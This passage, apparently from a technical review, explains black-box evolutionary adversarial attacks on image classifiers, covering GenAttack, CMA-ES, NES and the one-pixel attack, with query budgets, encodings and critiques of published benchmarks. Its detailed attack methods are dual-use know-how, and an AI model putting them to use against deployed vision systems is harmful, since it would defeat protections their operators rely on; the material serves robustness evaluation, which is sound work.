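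*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* takes the majority label over 50 draws to avoid the noise of a single final draw, but this also changes what the evaluator measures. A perturbation with p = 0.4 fools the classifier on 40% of single draws, but has only about a 6% chance of fooling it on more than half of 50 draws. The same paper re-evaluated perturbed images from an earlier attack on purification defences and found substantially higher robust accuracy than originally reported. There is no agreed standard, and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) still describes the proper treatment of randomness in robustness evaluation as a matter of debate.

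### Scoring the candidates

The fooling probability is what the attacker wants to raise, but it is a poor guide at the start of a search. Most small perturbations have p close to zero, and one query shows only whether the label changed. With score-based access, the attacker can use a fitness that changes gradually. A common choice is the expected margin,

M(δ) = E[f_y(x + δ, r) − max f_c(x + δ, r)],

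where f_c is the score for label c, the maximum is over all labels other than the true label y, and the expectation is over draws r. The search tries to make M as small as possible. Another choice is the expected logarithm of the true label's probability. For their targeted attack on pixel dropping, Alzantot and colleagues combined the two ideas and maximised

E[log f_t(x + δ, r) − log max f_c(x + δ, r)],

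where t is the target label and the maximum is over all other labels. They estimated the expectation by querying each candidate 32 times.

The choice between a margin and a log-probability seems to affect the number of queries more than the success rate. Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019), in *Yet Another But More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack*, compared both on an ImageNet network without a randomized defence. With one simple evolution strategy, switching from the log-probability to the margin raised the success rate from 97.3% to 98.8% and cut the average number of queries from 510 to 347. Most of their other algorithms also needed fewer queries with the margin.

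Neither fitness is the same as p, and either can rank candidates differently from p. Suppose candidate A has a margin of −0.1 in 70% of draws and +0.6 in the rest, while candidate B has a margin of −0.9 in 30% of draws and +0.1 in the rest. A fools the classifier more than twice as often, with p = 0.7 against 0.3, but its expected margin is +0.11 and B's is −0.20, so a search that minimizes expected margin keeps B. A logarithm can make this worse because a fall in the true label's probability from 0.01 to 0.001 counts as much as a fall from 1 to 0.1, although the classifier was already wrong before the smaller fall. The evaluator can use a smooth fitness to guide the search and then choose among the best few candidates by their estimated p.

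### Encoding the perturbation

The encoding determines which perturbations the search can propose and how easily it can move between them. The most direct encoding is a box, in which each of the d pixel values has its own δ between −ε and ε. After a mutation, the attacker clips any δ outside this range, then clips the perturbed image to the range 0 to 1. The box contains every perturbation that the size limit allows, but most of its volume consists of weak ones. FGSM moves every value by the full ε, while uniform random values in the box have a root-mean-square size of only ε/√3, about 58% of ε. Clipping to the pixel range also wastes some mutations. A nearly black pixel with value 0.02 can become darker by only 0.02, so every larger decrease gives the same image.

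For the many optimisers that expect unbounded variables, Meunier and colleagues write the perturbation as ε·tanh(τ), where τ can be any real number and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. The size limit then holds automatically, and the encoding can represent any point strictly inside the box. But the best perturbations usually lie at or near the edge, and reaching the edge would require an infinite τ. Raising a pixel's perturbation from 0.9ε to 0.99ε means raising τ from 1.47 to 2.65, so the search slows down near the edge. Meunier and colleagues therefore recommend algorithms that enlarge their steps quickly or sometimes take very large ones.

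A third encoding allows only the corners of the box, where every value is +ε or −ε. FGSM's perturbations lie at these corners, and Meunier and colleagues cite earlier work which found that most PGD perturbations do too. The search uses the full perturbation size from the first query, but it can't leave a pixel unchanged or change it by a smaller amount. To apply continuous optimisers to this discrete problem, Meunier and colleagues let the optimiser adjust the probability that each value is +ε.

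They tested both encodings with the same algorithm, a version of the evolution strategy CMA-ES, on the ImageNet network Inception-v3 at ε = 0.05:

| Goal and query limit | Encoding | Median queries | Average queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, 10,000 | ε·tanh(τ) | 191 | 623 | 98.7% |
| Untargeted, 10,000 | Corners | 38 | 485 | 97.4% |
| Targeted, 100,000 | ε·tanh(τ) | 3,797 | 6,768 | 94.0% |
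| Targeted, 100,000 | Corners | 4,619 | 8,957 | 64.2% |

Searching only the corners is a good way to find any wrong label quickly. A targeted attack needs more precision, and the restriction lowered this algorithm's success rate by 30 percentage points.

All three encodings become easier to search on a coarser grid. With tiling, every pixel in a square tile receives the same change. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, but a grid of 50 by 50 tiles leaves 7,500 to search. Alzantot and colleagues instead enlarge a small perturbation to the size of the image by bilinear resizing, which averages neighbouring values and so never exceeds ε. Together with mutation settings that adapt during the search, resizing cut the median number of queries for a targeted attack on Inception-v3 from 97,493 to 11,081.

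Tiling prevents the search from finding patterns finer than the grid. Suppose a tile covers four pixels in a linear model, with gradient entries 3, 2, 2 and −1. Changing each pixel separately raises the loss by 8ε, while changing them together raises it by 6ε. If the entries are 3, −2, 2 and −3, separate changes raise the loss by 10ε and a shared change does not raise it at all. Ilyas and colleagues observed that neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar gradient entries, which is why tiling works on them. A defence that shifts or resizes the image may also disturb a coarse pattern less than a fine one, but the experiments above did not test this.

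### Any size, within reason

A gradient-free search can look for a perturbation of "arbitrary size" in the sense that ε is a setting. Each encoding above scales with ε, so the same program runs at 0.01 or 0.3. FGSM has the same setting, so this alone is not an advantage, but the attacks behave differently as ε grows. FGSM computes a direction at the original image and always moves the full distance. If the classifier is wrong along this direction only for steps between 0.05 and 0.15, FGSM succeeds at ε = 0.1 and fails at ε = 0.2, although the smaller perturbation is still allowed.

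Dong, Liao and colleagues documented this early on in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017). They attacked Inception-v3 with white-box access and raised ε from 1 to 40 brightness levels out of 255. Iterative attacks, which take many small gradient steps, soon fooled the network on every image, while the success rate of one-step FGSM fell at the larger sizes. At 16 levels, FGSM succeeded on 72.3% of images and the iterative attack on 100%. Dong and colleagues attributed the decline largely to FGSM's assumption of linearity, which fails far from the original image. The more successful attacks also used gradients, so the result is not evidence against using them. An evaluator who wants to keep FGSM can at least test several step lengths along the same direction, which takes one query per length against a deterministic classifier.

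The box at ε = 0.2 contains every perturbation in the box at ε = 0.1, so the best available perturbation can't get worse as ε grows. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) use this as a test in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. If the success rate ever falls as ε rises, the attack is probably flawed. The corner encoding lacks this guarantee because the corners of the larger box do not include those of the smaller one, so a search over corners can overshoot, as FGSM can. A search in the full box may also do slightly worse at a larger ε if its budget is too small for it to converge.

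Some attacks replace or supplement the size limit with a penalty. They maximise

−log f_y(x + δ) − α‖δ‖²,

where ‖δ‖ is the L2 size and α sets how heavily size counts. A penalty is useful when the question is how small a perturbation can be, but it does not deliver a chosen size. As Dong and colleagues point out, an attack that only penalises distance can't guarantee that the result stays below the required value. The same α can also give a small perturbation on one image and a large one on the next. With a hard limit, the evaluator can find an approximate minimum by binary search on ε, running the attack again at each value. Seven rounds narrow the range from 0.2 to about 0.002 and use up to seven budgets.

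The size limit ε can't be set arbitrarily high in practice, because a large enough change destroys the image. Carlini and colleagues note that ε = 0.5 allows the attacker to turn any image into a uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. By their estimate, most CIFAR-10 images become completely unrecognisable at about 0.2, while handwritten digits often remain legible at 0.3. If a person can no longer tell what the image shows, a "wrong" label is not evidence of a weakness. They also advise testing a defence within the limits its designers claim. An attack outside those limits can be informative, but it doesn't refute the claim.

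Large perturbations can also succeed without any search. Meunier and colleagues found that a single random pattern of tiles, each shifted by +ε or −ε, often fooled ImageNet networks at ε = 0.05. This partly explains their low median query counts, since the first few candidates of an evolution strategy are close to random. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per image as a check. An evaluator who reports a search result at some ε should also report the success rate of random noise at the same ε, with the same number of queries and success criterion, using tiled noise if the search is tiled.

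### Fixing the budget

The cost of an evolutionary search is easy to set in advance:

B = candidates per generation × generations × repeats.

With no repeats, a budget of 10,000 queries allows 100 generations of 100 candidates or 1,666 generations of six. Alzantot and colleagues chose six after a test on 20 images, in which larger populations needed fewer generations but more queries in total. The formula does not include the number of pixels. By contrast, estimating a gradient one pixel value at a time takes more queries as the image grows. Ilyas and colleagues counted 268,204 queries for a 299-by-299 colour image. If the attacker queries both sides of the current point for each value, the count is 299 × 299 × 3 × 2 = 536,406.

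This comparison overstates the advantage of evolutionary search, since practical gradient estimators measure the change along a modest number of random directions or update a few coordinates at a time, rather than working through every coordinate. Alzantot and colleagues compared their genetic algorithm with one such estimator on Inception-v3. At ε = 0.05, the genetic algorithm used a median of 11,081 queries, 25% fewer than the estimator's 14,737.

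A fixed budget limits how long the search can run, but image size still affects whether it succeeds. Each pixel contributes a smaller share of the total effect in a larger image, so randomly changing a few pixels achieves less, which is why coarser grids matter so much on ImageNet.

Query counts from different papers are comparable only if they are computed the same way. *STROKE* (2026), an attack that draws simple shapes over an image, follows a common convention. It reports the success rate within 5,000 and 10,000 queries and counts each failed attack at the full limit in the average. Alzantot and colleagues computed their medians over successful attacks only. Consider an attack that fools half the images in 100 queries each and fails on the rest after 10,000. Its average is 5,050 queries under the first convention, and its median is 100 under the second.

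Query counts can also leave out repeated evaluations. For pixel dropping, Alzantot and colleagues list a median of 5,888 × 32 queries, which is 188,416 evaluations of the classifier. Their stated limit for CIFAR-10 was 100,000 queries, which can't have included the repeats. Against a randomized defence, B should count every evaluation, including the retests that confirm a success.

### Seven optimisers on the same problem

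In *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Zarzecki and Arabas (2026) varied both the size limit and the optimiser. They compared a classical evolutionary algorithm, four versions of differential evolution (which builds new candidates from the differences between old ones), and two newer methods, Grey Wolf Optimizer and INFO. All seven searched the box with clipping, started from uniform random noise and used a software library's default settings. With a population of 500 and up to 500 iterations, a run could test up to 250,000 candidates. The targets were a small CIFAR-10 network and the standard ImageNet network ResNet-18, and neither had a randomized defence.

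The fitness was the penalised log-probability given above. The table shows the lowest and highest success rates among the seven optimisers:

| Dataset and penalty | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, α = 0 | 0–2.6% | 1.3–28.6% | 10.4–59.7% |
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.1 | 0–3.9% | 26.0–61.0% | 53.3–97.4% |
| ImageNet, α = 0 | 0% | 10–60% | 15–100% |
| ImageNet, α = 0.1 | 0% | 50–90% | 85–100% |

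Zarzecki and Arabas conclude that ε was the most decisive factor on CIFAR-10. This is clearly true without a penalty. Apart from Grey Wolf Optimizer, which did badly, the methods were within 7 points of each other at every ε, while raising ε from 0.01 to 0.2 increased their success rates by more than 50 points. With a penalty weight of α = 0.1, the optimiser mattered much more, and at ε = 0.2 the rates ranged from 53.3% for INFO to 97.4% for the evolutionary algorithm. Raising α to 10 or 100 brought no further overall gain on CIFAR-10. The published rates are multiples of 1/77 on CIFAR-10 and 1/20 on ImageNet, which suggests small samples of 77 and 20 attacked images. One ImageNet image would then change the success rate by 5 points.

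The query counts raise doubts about how much the search contributed. The tables list the average number of queries before the first successful perturbation. With α = 0, this number is 1.0 in every row with any successes except one, where it is 1.1. Taken literally, this means the first random perturbation was enough. It is hard to believe that the first perturbation worked on 22 CIFAR-10 images in one row while no later candidate worked on any of the others, so the column more likely counts generations. Even then, success came in the first generation, when the candidates were still random noise or at most one round of changes away from it. The success rates without a penalty therefore mainly measure how often a batch of 500 noisy images includes one that fools the network.

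The perturbation sizes support this for the evolutionary algorithm. Uniform noise has root-mean-square sizes of 0.0058, 0.0577 and 0.1155 at the three values of ε. The algorithm's successful perturbations on CIFAR-10 measured 0.0057, 0.0565 and 0.1110, and clipping to the pixel range could explain why they were slightly smaller. Basic differential evolution produced larger perturbations, 0.0708 at ε = 0.1, so these were not plain uniform noise.

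With a penalty, the averages rise as high as 54. If these are queries, the typical success still falls within the random starting population of 500. If they are generations, the search contributed to the successes in those runs, but the penalty's effect is hard to explain. With α = 0, hardly any attack succeeded after the first generation, yet adding a small penalty roughly doubled the success rate of several methods at ε = 0.1. Zarzecki and Arabas suggest that the penalty pulls the population towards smaller perturbations that still cross the decision boundary, but this does not explain why up to 499 further generations achieved almost nothing without it. The definition of the penalty is also unclear, because the formula squares the L2 size but the reported fitness values fit the unsquared size. For the evolutionary algorithm at ε = 0.01 and α = 100, the reported fitness is −28.85, while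 the unsquared penalty would be about 29 and the squared one about 8.

The paper also argues that the problem has many local optima, which would favour methods that explore widely. Its evidence is a simple local search that raises random pixel values until the label changes, then shrinks each change as far as it can. Runs with different random seeds ended with different perturbations. But the same would happen with a linear classifier, because many sets of pixels can push the score across the boundary and the order of the random choices determines which set the search uses. The conclusion may well be right for deep networks, but this test can't establish it.

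The choice of algorithm may still matter despite these results. The highest CIFAR-10 success rate at ε = 0.1, across all optimisers and penalties, was 81.8%. Alzantot and colleagues reached 96.5% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.05, in the harder targeted setting, with a population of six and a median of 804 queries. The two studies attacked different networks, so the gap can't be attributed to the algorithms alone, but it suggests that a search with a large population and default settings can use much of its budget poorly.

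## Genetic algorithms and evolution strategies

GenAttack, the search with a population of six, is a genetic algorithm, so it combines pairs of candidates as well as mutating them. Evolution strategies, the other main family, sample candidates from a probability distribution and shift that distribution towards the better ones. None of the experiments below used a randomized classifier, so they show how the algorithms compare when scores are reliable.

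### How GenAttack works

Alzantot and colleagues designed GenAttack for targeted attacks with score-based access. Each run attacks one image and has one target label t:

1. Make N copies of the image and add uniform random noise between −ε and ε to every pixel value.
2. Query each candidate and compute its fitness, F = log f_t − log Σ f_c, where f_t is the target's probability and the sum covers all other labels.
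3. Stop if the fittest candidate receives label t. Otherwise copy this "elite" candidate unchanged into the next generation.
4. Draw two parents for each of the other N − 1 places. Candidate i has probability exp(F_i/τ) / Σ exp(F_j/τ) of selection, a formula known as the softmax.
5. Build a child by taking each pixel value from one parent or the other at random (crossover).
6. With probability ρ for each pixel value, add a uniform random number between −αε and αε (mutation).
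7. Clip the child to the allowed perturbation size, and return to step 2 when the new generation is complete.

The elite rule ensures that the best fitness never falls from one generation to the next. The temperature τ sets how strongly selection favours fitter candidates. With τ = 0.3, the default in the released code, a candidate is 28 times as likely to become a parent as one whose fitness is lower by 1.

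On ImageNet, the mutation settings decay as the search gets stuck:

ρ = max(0.1, 0.5 × 0.9^k) and α = max(0.15, 0.4 × 0.9^k),

where k goes up by one whenever the elite has not improved for 100 generations. At first about half of the values change in each child, by up to 0.4ε. After ten such plateaus α reaches its minimum, and after 16 so does ρ. Large mutations are useful early on, when almost any direction is worth trying, but later they are more likely to undo progress. For handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, Alzantot and colleagues kept both settings fixed, at ρ = 0.05 and α = 1.

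### One generation with six candidates

Suppose that ε = 0.05 and τ = 0.3, and that the six candidates give the target label these probabilities:

| Candidate | Target probability | Fitness F | Chance of selection per draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.020 | −3.89 | 42.4% |
| B | 0.018 | −4.00 | 29.6% |
| C | 0.015 | −4.18 | 16.0% |
| D | 0.012 | −4.41 | 7.5% |
| E | 0.010 | −4.60 | 4.1% |
| F | 0.005 | −5.29 | 0.4% |

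Candidate A is the elite and survives unchanged. The algorithm then draws five pairs of parents. In about 30% of pairs, both parents are the same candidate, so crossover only copies it and any change has to come from mutation.

Suppose the first pair is A and C. For four pixel values, A's perturbation is (+0.03, −0.05, +0.01, +0.04) and C's is (−0.02, −0.01, +0.05, −0.03). Crossover happens to take the third value from C and the others from A, giving (+0.03, −0.05, +0.05, +0.04). With α = 0.4, mutation can move a value by up to 0.02. It changes the second by −0.012 and the fourth by +0.007. The second is now −0.062, outside the limit, so clipping returns it to −0.05. The finished child is (+0.03, −0.05, +0.05, +0.047). Four more children complete the generation, and the attacker queries the classifier with all five.

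### An error in the printed crossover formula

The paper states that the first parent supplies each pixel value with probability

p = F₁ / (F₁ + F₂).

For A and C this gives 0.48, so C, the worse parent, supplies slightly more than half of the child. For A and F, the worst candidate, F, supplies 58%. Against a deterministic classifier, the formula would favour the worse parent in every generation, because fitness is positive only if the target's probability is above one half, and by then the classifier gives the target label and the attack stops. Against a randomized classifier, a candidate with positive fitness can remain in the population because it failed a retest. Fitnesses of +1 and −3 would then give −0.5, which is not a valid probability.

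The code that Alzantot and colleagues released avoids this problem by using the selection probabilities from step 4 instead of raw fitness. A therefore supplies 73% of its child with C and 99% of its child with F. An evaluator who implements the attack from the paper alone would get a weaker version.

The code also differs from the paper in other ways. It starts by perturbing only a fraction ρ of the pixel values, although with decaying settings it then mutates every value for the first ten generations. It clips the image before each query but not the stored perturbation, which can drift outside the limit. If the target's probability is more than 0.4 below the top label's, it waits for 300 generations without progress, not 100, before reducing the mutation settings. The paper gives a population of six for CIFAR-10, while the example commands Alzantot provides with the code use four.

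The code counts only N − 1 new queries per generation, treating the elite's score as already known, but it evaluates the elite again each time. This makes no difference with a deterministic classifier, but a randomized one returns a new score, so the repeated evaluation should count toward the query budget.

### Results on undefended networks

Alzantot and colleagues compared GenAttack with ZOO, an earlier attack that estimates the gradient one coordinate at a time, with two queries per coordinate. They attacked 1,000 images of handwritten digits, 1,000 from CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet, with a random target label for each image. Their medians include only successful attacks.

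| Dataset and ε | GenAttack success rate | Median queries | ZOO success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0.3 | 100% | 996 | 98% | 2,118,222 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.05 | 96.5% | 804 | 93.3% | 2,064,798 |
| ImageNet, 0.05 | 100% | 11,081 | 18% | 2,611,456 |

GenAttack used about 2,600 times fewer queries on CIFAR-10 and 236 times fewer on ImageNet. With five new candidates per generation, its median query counts correspond to about 160 generations on CIFAR-10 and 2,216 on ImageNet. The same ImageNet attack succeeded on 95% of images, with a median of 21,966 queries, against a network trained on perturbations from other models.

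These ratios reflect the properties of ZOO more than those of genetic algorithms. ZOO is designed to keep the L2 size of the perturbation small and has no hard L∞ limit, so Alzantot and colleagues set ε to the average L∞ size of ZOO's successful perturbations. More efficient gradient estimators than ZOO also appeared in the same year.

### The (1+1) evolution strategy

The simplest evolution strategy keeps a single candidate m. In each round it creates

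m' = m + σX,

where X is a random vector and σ is the step size, and keeps m' if its score is at least as good. Meunier and colleagues double σ after each success and divide it by 2^(1/4), about 1.19, after each failure. One success and four failures therefore leave σ unchanged, which is why this is called the one-fifth rule. If more than a fifth of the new candidates succeed, the steps are probably too short and σ grows. If fewer do, σ shrinks.

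X usually has Gaussian entries, but Meunier and colleagues got better results with Cauchy entries. The Cauchy distribution has heavy tails. An entry is larger than 3 in absolute value 20% of the time, compared with 0.3% for a standard Gaussian. A typical step therefore changes many values a little and some a lot.

Cauchy steps suit the encoding ε·tanh(τ), where τ is now the search variable and the perturbation approaches its size limit ε only as |τ| goes to infinity. If the search starts from zero with σ = 1, the first Cauchy step puts 38% of the values within 10% of the limit, compared with 14% for a Gaussian step. On the ImageNet network Inception-v3, with a 50-by-50 grid of tiles and 10,000 queries, switching from Gaussian to Cauchy steps raised the untargeted success rate from 92.8% to 97.3%. The median number of queries fell only from 66 to 63, so the larger steps mainly helped on difficult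 images.

An untargeted attack on ImageNet can end in any of 999 wrong labels, so it benefits from searching a large region quickly. A targeted attack has to reach one particular label. As it gets close, most values are already useful, and a step that changes a fifth of them by a large amount is likely to undo progress. The one-fifth rule can correct for this only by shrinking σ for all values, including those that still need to change a lot.

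### CMA-ES

The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, or CMA-ES, adapts the shape of its steps as well as their length. It draws a batch of candidates from a Gaussian distribution with mean m and covariance σ²C, ranks them by fitness, and moves m to a weighted average of the best. It then updates the matrix C:

C ← (1 − c)C + (c/b)·ppᵀ + c(1 − 1/b) Σ wᵢyᵢyᵢᵀ.

Here yᵢ is the step that produced the i-th best candidate, divided by σ, and wᵢ is its weight. The vector p accumulates the recent movement of the mean, and b and c are constants. The first term keeps most of the old matrix, and the other two make steps similar to the successful ones more likely. A separate rule adjusts σ, increasing it when successive moves of the mean point in the same direction.

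Suppose the two best candidates changed two tiles by steps of (2, 1.5) and (1, 1.2). With equal weights, the sum adds the average product of their entries, 2.1, to the off-diagonal part of the covariance matrix C. Later candidates will then tend to brighten or darken both tiles together. The diagonal form of CMA-ES keeps only the average squares, 2.5 and 1.8, so it adapts a separate step size for each tile but does not record that the two moved together.

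The full matrix C has about 28 million distinct entries for the 7,500 values of a 50-by-50 grid, and would have 36 billion for an untiled 299-by-299 image. The diagonal form stores only one number per value, so its memory use grows in proportion to the size of the perturbation.

CMA-ES and the (1+1) strategy use only the order of the scores. Doubling every score would therefore not affect them, but it would sharpen the softmax in GenAttack.

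### How the evolution strategies compare

Meunier and colleagues tested these algorithms on Inception-v3 at ε = 0.05, with up to 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones. The results below are for the 50-by-50 grid and the log-probability fitness.

| Algorithm | Untargeted success | Average queries | Median queries | Targeted success | Average queries | Median queries |
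|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CMA-ES | 99.2% | 630 | 259 | 100% | 6,662 | 4,692 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 98.7% | 623 | 191 | 94.0% | 6,768 | 3,797 |
| (1+1), Cauchy steps | 97.3% | 510 | 63 | 83.2% | 9,789 | 6,049 |
| (1+1), Gaussian steps | 92.8% | 661 | 66 | – | – | – |
| Differential evolution | 76.0% | 699 | 149 | – | – | – |
| Random search | 38.2% | 527 | 5 | – | – | – |

The query averages must exclude failed attacks, because random search failed on 61.8% of images and would average above 6,000 queries if each failure counted as 10,000. Counting failures at the full query limit reverses the order of the top three methods in the untargeted test, where the Cauchy strategy then averages about 766 queries, diagonal CMA-ES 745 and full CMA-ES 705. In the targeted test, the differences become very large, with averages of about 24,900, 12,400 and 6,700 respectively.

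Meunier and colleagues had expected targeted attacks, which need precision, to favour algorithms such as diagonal CMA-ES, which adapts a separate step size for each value without having to learn a full matrix. The results only partly support this. Diagonal CMA-ES had the lowest median query count, but it failed on 6% of images, while full CMA-ES failed on none. Full CMA-ES took much longer to run but did not need more queries on average.

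The gap also widens when the allowed perturbation is small. In untargeted attacks at ε = 0.01, full CMA-ES succeeded on 80.4% of images, diagonal CMA-ES on 79.2% and the Cauchy strategy on 72.1%.

Another test used a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training, at ε = 0.03125 and with 20,000 queries. Full CMA-ES succeeded on 40.2% of images and white-box PGD on 36%. Such a result can be a sign that the gradients are unreliable, but here the more likely reason is that 20 PGD steps were too few. An evaluator who gets this result should strengthen the gradient attack before drawing conclusions about the defence.

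Qiu, Custode and Iacca (2021), in *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies*, also found CMA-ES well ahead. They compared it with a (1+1) strategy and with natural evolution strategies (NES), a method that estimates gradients. All three searched a 32-by-32 grid with up to 10,000 queries. The success rates on the ImageNet network ResNet-50 were:

| Attack | (1+1) | NES | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
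| Untargeted, ε = 0.01 | 22.1% | 35.7% | 83.5% |
| Untargeted, ε = 0.05 | 70.7% | 89.8% | 99.9% |
| Untargeted, ε = 0.09 | 95.3% | 98.9% | 100% |
| Targeted | 6.2% | 4.2% | 77.1% |

At ε = 0.09 the median was one or two queries for all three algorithms, so the random starting point was usually enough and the choice between them hardly mattered. The low figures for NES also reflect the population size of one that Qiu and colleagues gave it, which meant each step relied on a single random sample.

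### Natural evolution strategies and the blurred border

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used NES quite differently. Despite the name, their attack is gradient estimation followed by PGD. It draws Gaussian vectors u₁ to uₙ, queries the classifier on both sides of the current image along each, and computes

g = (1 / 2nσ) Σ uᵢ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)],

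where P is the probability of the target label. If moving along uᵢ raises P, the sum adds a multiple of uᵢ, and if it lowers P, the sum subtracts one. The attack then takes a PGD step along the sign of g. With a budget of B queries and 2n queries per estimate, it can take B/2n steps.

The three-input classifier illustrates the averaging, with s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ + 0.1 in place of P. Because s is linear, each pair of queries gives exactly uᵢ times the slope along uᵢ. The vector u₁ = (1, −1, 0.5) has slope 5.5 and contributes (5.5, −5.5, 2.75), which has the correct signs. The vector u₂ = (−0.5, −1.2, 0.8) has slope 3.4 and contributes (−1.7, −4.08, 2.72), which has the wrong sign for the first input. The average, (1.9, −4.8, 2.7), has the correct sign for every input, and a step against these signs is the FGSM perturbation, found in four queries.

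On Inception-v3 at ε = 0.05, Ilyas and colleagues' targeted attack succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images with a median of 11,550 queries. That is 4% more than GenAttack's 11,081, too small a difference to show that either attack is more efficient. The 25% saving mentioned earlier was calculated from a higher query count for Ilyas and colleagues' attack.

The two kinds of attack are closely related mathematically, although one calculates a direction for every pixel and the other accepts or rejects whole candidates. Meunier and colleagues note that CMA-ES and the (1+1) strategy can both be seen as gradient methods that adjust the distribution of candidates instead of the image.

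Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2025), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, make the link precise for a method called consensus hopping. To minimise a function f, it samples points c + σξⱼ around the current point c, with Gaussian ξⱼ, and moves to their average, weighted by exp(−αf), where α sets how strongly better points count. For small σ,

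exp(−αf(c + σξ)) ≈ exp(−αf(c)) · (1 − ασ∇f(c)·ξ).

The weighted average of many ξⱼ is then about −ασ∇f(c), and the move from c is σ times that, or −ασ²∇f(c). This is a gradient descent step, although the method only takes an average of candidates that favours the better ones. Roith and colleagues prove that with infinitely many samples, consensus hopping and NES approximate the gradient with comparable errors. CMA-ES also moves its mean to a rank-weighted average of good candidates, so it too tends to move downhill.

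An evaluator shouldn't assume that a gradient-free method is immune to whatever defeats gradient estimation. Alzantot and colleagues argue that gradient estimators can't be applied directly to defences with non-differentiable steps, and ZOO did fail on ImageNet. It succeeded on 8% of images when the defence reduced the number of brightness levels and on none when it compressed the image as a JPEG, while GenAttack succeeded on 95% and 89% respectively. However, ZOO measures slopes with tiny steps, which often leave a rounded value unchanged. NES estimates the gradient of the score averaged over Gaussian noise, which is smooth even if the score itself has jumps, so it can still get a useful direction if σ is large enough to cross the rounding steps.

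### Differential evolution and the one-pixel attack

Differential evolution creates a new candidate from three existing ones, a + F(b − c), where F is now a fixed scaling factor. The new candidate replaces its parent if it scores better. As the population converges, the differences b − c shrink, and so do the steps.

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, applied differential evolution to an attack that may change only one pixel, but by any amount. Each of the 400 candidates consists of five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour (*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, 2018). The attack used no crossover and set F, the factor that scales the difference between two candidates, to 0.5 (*Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution*, 2018). If the three candidates used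 to make a new one place their pixel in columns 12, 20 and 8, the new one places its pixel in column 12 + 0.5 × (20 − 8) = 18. The row and colours are calculated the same way.

Su and colleagues could get 68.36% of CIFAR-10 test images and 16.04% of ImageNet test images classified as at least one target label by changing one pixel. Since that pixel can change from black to white, the L∞ size of the perturbation can be as large as 1, and the result is only weak evidence about robustness at a small ε.

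Differential evolution did much worse on Meunier and colleagues' 7,500-value problem, with an untargeted success rate of 76.0%. They suggest that it converges too slowly when the best values lie at infinity. That explanation depends on the tanh encoding, so the method may be more competitive when values are clipped to a box instead. Zarzecki and Arabas used clipping, and a version of differential evolution that adapts its own settings was one of the two best methods in their test.

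### Later genetic algorithms and current use

*An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* (Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper, 2022) presents QuEry Attack, an untargeted genetic algorithm built around patterns that image networks handle badly. Its 70 starting candidates have vertical stripes, one pixel wide, of +ε or −ε in each colour. Mutation shifts all the values in a random square by the same amount, enough to push them to the edge of the allowed range. The square covers 10% of the image at first and shrinks during the search. Crossover swaps a continuous run of pixels between parents, which preserves local patterns that GenAttack's pixel-by-pixel mixing would break up. Each parent is the best of 25 randomly chosen candidates.

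Lapid and colleagues criticise GenAttack for choosing parents in proportion to fitness, a method they call outdated because of known problems. GenAttack's softmax avoids one of these problems because it works with negative fitness, but it is still sensitive to the scale of the scores. Choosing the best of a random group depends only on the order of the scores.

With 200 images per test and ε = 6/255, QuEry Attack succeeded on 99.5% of ImageNet images against Inception-v3, with a median of 276 queries. Square Attack, the random search mentioned earlier, succeeded on 99.0%, with a median of 263. At ε = 24/255, QuEry Attack's median was a single query, so the stripes alone typically fooled the network without any evolution.

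Its advantage looks larger on CIFAR-10, but the comparison there is doubtful. Square Attack's success rate against one network fell from 95.5% to 89.5% as ε rose from 6/255 to 24/255. By Carlini and colleagues' test, this drop suggests that Square Attack was configured or implemented incorrectly.

Most of these results are for Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, networks from 2014 and 2015. They are more useful for comparing algorithms than for predicting how many queries an attack on a current classifier will need. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, survey the field as of October 2026. They still present GenAttack and the one-pixel attack as the field's starting points, and describe a shift towards attackers with less information. One newer attack, EvoIBA, runs a diagonal CMA-ES near the boundary between two labels and needs only the predicted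 label. The survey doesn't rank the algorithms by performance. It recommends comparing them at a fixed budget over several independent runs, and reporting the spread as well as the median.

Recent benchmarks don't settle the ranking either. Zarzecki and Arabas left out CMA-ES and the (1+1) strategy, which had done best in Meunier and colleagues' test. In a September 2026 version of their paper, Roith and colleagues tested consensus-based optimization, in which each candidate moves gradually towards the weighted average. It beat comparable methods in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 and untargeted attacks on ImageNet, but came last in targeted attacks on ImageNet, where NES and consensus hopping were about equal. As with the Cauchy strategy, an algorithm that does best on easy attacks may be a poor choice for hard ones.

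### Choosing an algorithm

The number of values to search, the budget and the goal together suggest a first choice:

| Search problem | First choice |
|---|---|
| A handful of variables, such as one pixel's position and colour | Differential evolution |
| Untargeted, ε around 0.05, a few hundred candidates | (1+1) strategy with Cauchy steps |
| Untargeted, ε around 0.01 or thousands of candidates | Full CMA-ES on a coarse grid |
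| Targeted, up to several thousand values | Full CMA-ES, or the diagonal form if computing time is short |
| Targeted, tens of thousands of values | Diagonal CMA-ES or GenAttack |

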